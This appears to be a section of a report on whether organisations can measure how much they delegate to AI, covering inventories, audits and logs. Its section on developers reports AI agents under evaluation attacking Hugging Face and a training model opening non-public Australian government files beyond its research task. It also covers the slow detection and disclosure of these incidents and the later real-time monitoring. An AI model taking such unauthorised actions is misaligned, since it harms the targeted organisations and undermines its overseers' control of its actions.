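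GAO found these omissions by reading documents and interviewing officials, so they are examples, not an estimate of how many tools were missing. The IRS could not have supplied an estimate either, because as of May 2025 its purchasing staff had not reviewed existing contracts for AI, leaving thousands of contract documents unexamined. The agency already had software, listed in the inventory, with an AI feature that could search the full text of its contracts, but purchasing officials had no plans to use it for such a review.

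GAO found that 62 entries on the list, about half of the total, had at least one fault. More than a quarter of all entries left out the benefit the agency expected, and nearly 10% left out whether the tool was active or what stage it had reached. The team that ran the inventory had stopped its quality reviews in early 2025 because it had lost staff, and decided that partial entries were better than none.

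Other federal agencies have had similar problems. In an earlier review of 20 agencies' inventories, GAO found that only five gave comprehensive information about every use they reported. The Small Business Administration was required to publish an inventory but published none from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, all at an early stage. As with the employers, a missing document doesn't prove that officials were unaware of how their agency used AI.

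New York State's first inventory was much shorter, with 13 of roughly 100 state agencies listing a total of 19 programs, according to Zou (2026) in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*. The Department of Motor Vehicles left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The Office of Children and Family Services did not appear, although it had publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train its caseworkers. Chatbots in at least seven county social services departments were also missing.

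Some of these gaps may have been deliberate, because agencies could ask to have a tool withheld for privacy or safety, and the list excluded purely internal tools. Testimony from Dru Rai, director of the state's technology office, which was responsible for the list, is more telling. He told legislators that he wasn't sure whether agencies had withheld entries, but "would guess the list is smaller than it should be". Somebody in state or county government knew about each missing program, but Rai's office could only guess how many there were.

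Critics whom Zou interviewed described the federal inventories as more successful, and the IRS's list is certainly fuller than New York's. But both depend on agencies recognising their own AI and reporting it. New York City has the same difficulty. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still has no complete inventory and relies on agencies to self-report. The city published a record number of tools in March, which its Office of Technology and Innovation (2026) presents as progress in transparency. It may be, but the number would also rise if agencies were using more AI.

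Self-reporting works especially badly when an outside party uses the AI. In a 2023 audit, officials at the city's buildings department said they did not need AI policies because they did not use AI. But, as The Forum reported, the department let the inspectors who check the façades of tall buildings use AI to find defects, and did not require them to report it. The department's answer was accurate about its own employees, but the department relied on inspections that may have involved AI.

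### Developers who keep the records

AI developers should be the best-informed organisations. They run their agents on computers they control, can keep full transcripts of what the agents do, and can use models to review those transcripts. If developers are slow to learn what their agents have done, other organisations will probably be slower.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

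A week is fairly quick, but OpenAI took about two months to discover an earlier case. On 18 June, a model that OpenAI was training and testing opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics. The model's task was to research government spending on medicines, and OpenAI expected it to use published figures. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found out in mid-August, during a review of older training and evaluation activity prompted by the Hugging Face attack. The review also found activity affecting three other Australian public bodies.

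OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the event. It was unaware of what had happened for about the first eight weeks, but then knew for nearly four more weeks without telling the agency, which is a failure of disclosure. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the email went to a public mailbox that attracted hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. The agency reported the matter to the national cyber security centre five days later, so for those five days the information was somewhere in the agency but the responsible authority did not know.

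OpenAI must have kept some record of the June activity, because its review found that activity in August. Until then, it had no reason to look. In terms of the three-factor model, OpenAI recorded a high share of actions but attended to few of them. Without the attack on Hugging Face, the June records might have stayed unread for much longer. OpenAI is now checking for other cases as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, so in early October it still did not know how many there were.

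The delay can shrink once a company starts monitoring its models. OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it now monitors models in real time during training and testing, with alarms for unauthorised use of the internet. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that this monitoring let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours the week before. One case, described only by OpenAI, is limited evidence, but 48 hours is much shorter than 84 days.

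At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards testified that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no evidence of similar breaches of Australian government websites. Reading 200 million transcripts at a minute each would take one person about 1,700 working years, so software must have done nearly all of the review. The result therefore depends on how well that software recognises a breach. A company could also search every transcript for break-ins and still not know how many ordinary decisions its agents make.

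These incidents happened during internal training and testing, where developers run unfinished models. OpenAI was using an experimental model without all the safeguards of its public products, so overreach was probably more likely than in an ordinary office, though an ordinary office is also much less likely to notice it.

### Whether logs, inventories and audits measure extent

Organisations can use their authority over suppliers and staff to help find out what they delegate to AI, which counts against the argument that they will not know. A government can require disclosure in its contracts, and federal guidance now directs agencies to require suppliers to disclose their use of AI where appropriate. A firm can require its staff to use only agents that keep a log. Audits can also lead organisations to fix some of the gaps in their knowledge. After GAO's reports, the IRS began adding ID.me's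 tools to its inventory, and it has since clarified that its AI policy covers contractors.

However, these powers mostly help an organisation learn which systems it has. The usual instruments were not designed to measure how much those systems decide.

| Instrument | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which AI systems the organisation has | How many decisions each one makes |
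| Search of contracts | Which suppliers mention AI | AI that the contract doesn't mention, and how much it does |
| Bias audit | Whether a tool selects some groups less often than others | How much the employer relies on the tool |
| Action log | Each action an agent took | The total, unless someone adds it up, and most failures to act |
| Review after an incident | Past cases of the same kind | Decisions that nobody thought to look for |

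Even the number of systems is hard to interpret. The IRS has a model that helps choose tax returns to audit. The agency first developed it for research, and two other departments now use it to find people who may have underpaid. The IRS's AI inventory lists all three uses in one entry. GAO thinks the new uses should have separate entries, but IRS officials disagree because the goal is similar. An agency could therefore delegate much more to a model without adding an entry to its inventory. The details that GAO describes the IRS collecting would not show how many returns the model picked or how often an employee rejected its choice.

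Bias audits under Local Law 144 have a similar limit. They compare the rates at which a tool selects people of different races and sexes, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the auditor need not assess anything else. Employers using the same supplier's tool may pool their data, and the 18 employers in the study by Wright and colleagues had only 13 different reports between them. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 public reports covering 116 audits, but even a complete collection would not show how many applicants were rejected without anyone reading their applications.

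Logs come closest, because an organisation can calculate the extent of delegation from them. It could count how many decisions each system made last month, how many a person looked at, and how many that person changed. A low number of changes would be as ambiguous as a high approval rate for permission prompts. The number of decisions nobody looked at is easier to interpret. In the hiring example it is 1,800, and the employer could probably get it from its recruitment software in an afternoon.

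Organisations can count what they delegate more easily than individuals can. One analyst can do it for a firm with a thousand employees, whereas each owner of a personal agent has to do it alone or depend on the developer. But an employer that counted the 1,800 might also discover that Local Law 144 applies to its tool, and would then need to have the tool audited every year and notify applicants. Few firms will volunteer to measure how much they delegate if the main result is a new legal duty.
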